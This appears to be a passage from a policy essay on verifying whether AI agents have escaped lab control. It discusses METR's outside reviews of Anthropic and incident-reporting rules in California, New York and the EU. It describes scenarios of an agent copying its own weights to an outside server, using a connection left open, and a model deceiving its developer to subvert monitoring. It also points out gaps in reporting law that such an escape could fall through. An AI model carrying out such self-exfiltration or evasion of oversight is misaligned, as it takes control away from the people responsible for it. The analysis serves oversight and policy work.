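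Two METR publications show how access and redaction can vary in outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which important evidence was missing.

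Neither assessment was about escapes, but the same could happen with one that was. If investigators have better access, their report may contain more that the lab doesn't want to publish, which leaves the public more reliant on their judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on investigators' judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. She adds that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

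A claim that no weights left a network between two dates is much closer to what she is asking for than a claim that a model is safe. It has a definite subject and period, and a single copy outside would prove it false. The lab and the investigators could agree in advance on a few facts that the lab may not redact, such as the dates, the share of exits with complete records, and the number of seeded tests the staff noticed on the worst route. None of these would help a competitor build a better model. Details of the routes could help an attacker, so it makes sense to show those only to the investigators.

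### What labs have to report by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An agent could therefore copy its weights to an outside server without triggering either provision.

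Another category in the law requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some escapes could qualify, but an agent that simply used a connection somebody had left open would not. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether a lab has filed one.

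The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab might therefore break the law by announcing that its weights had never left when it had good reason to think otherwise, even if it didn't have to report the loss itself.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

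The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It doesn't obviously include an agent that made an unpermitted connection but did no damage.

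The EU's voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. Signatories should file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and the code lists self-exfiltration of the weights as an example. It is the only one of these rules that directly addresses an agent leaving in sense 4 when nobody has been hurt. The reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders know that OpenAI reported the German wiki but not when.
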